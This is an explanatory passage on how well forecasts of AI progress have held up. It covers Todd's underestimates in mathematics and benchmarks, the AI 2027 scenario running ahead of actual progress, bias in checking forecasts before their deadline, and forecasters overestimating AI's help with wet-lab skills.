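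Mathematics produced the largest error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI system's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, for a log score of ln 0.07 = −2.7. He also made five formal forecasts for a panel. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he forecast. If these were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about one time in twelve, or more often if the errors shared a cause.

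*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, describing faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on its quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the pace it described, and raised this to about 75% in July. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a standard software-engineering benchmark by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

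Many of the 2026 comparisons are biased because people made them before the deadline. If a forecast for the end of 2026 is too low, we can see this by September, but if it is too high, we can't tell until December. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, gives two tasks for each of five kinds, one that AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage roughly four of the first group and one of the second. The post checks in August, when it can confirm successes but cannot yet count failures. The 2022 tournament and the grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 avoid this bias.

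Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI helps in practical settings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that in a randomised trial of laboratory skills, the median forecast for how much language models would help was 27%, and the result was 5%. Superforecasters were more accurate than biology experts on that question. A forecaster who raises every prediction about AI to correct for underestimating benchmark scores will overestimate practical help even more.

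Forecasts with a good overall record can still be unreliable on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

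Todd traces his errors partly to the change of trend in 2024. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This resembles the half correction that economists use after a possible break, but here the full correction would have been more accurate. By the end of 2025 he had moved to the faster trend, and he says his forecasts since then have been more accurate.
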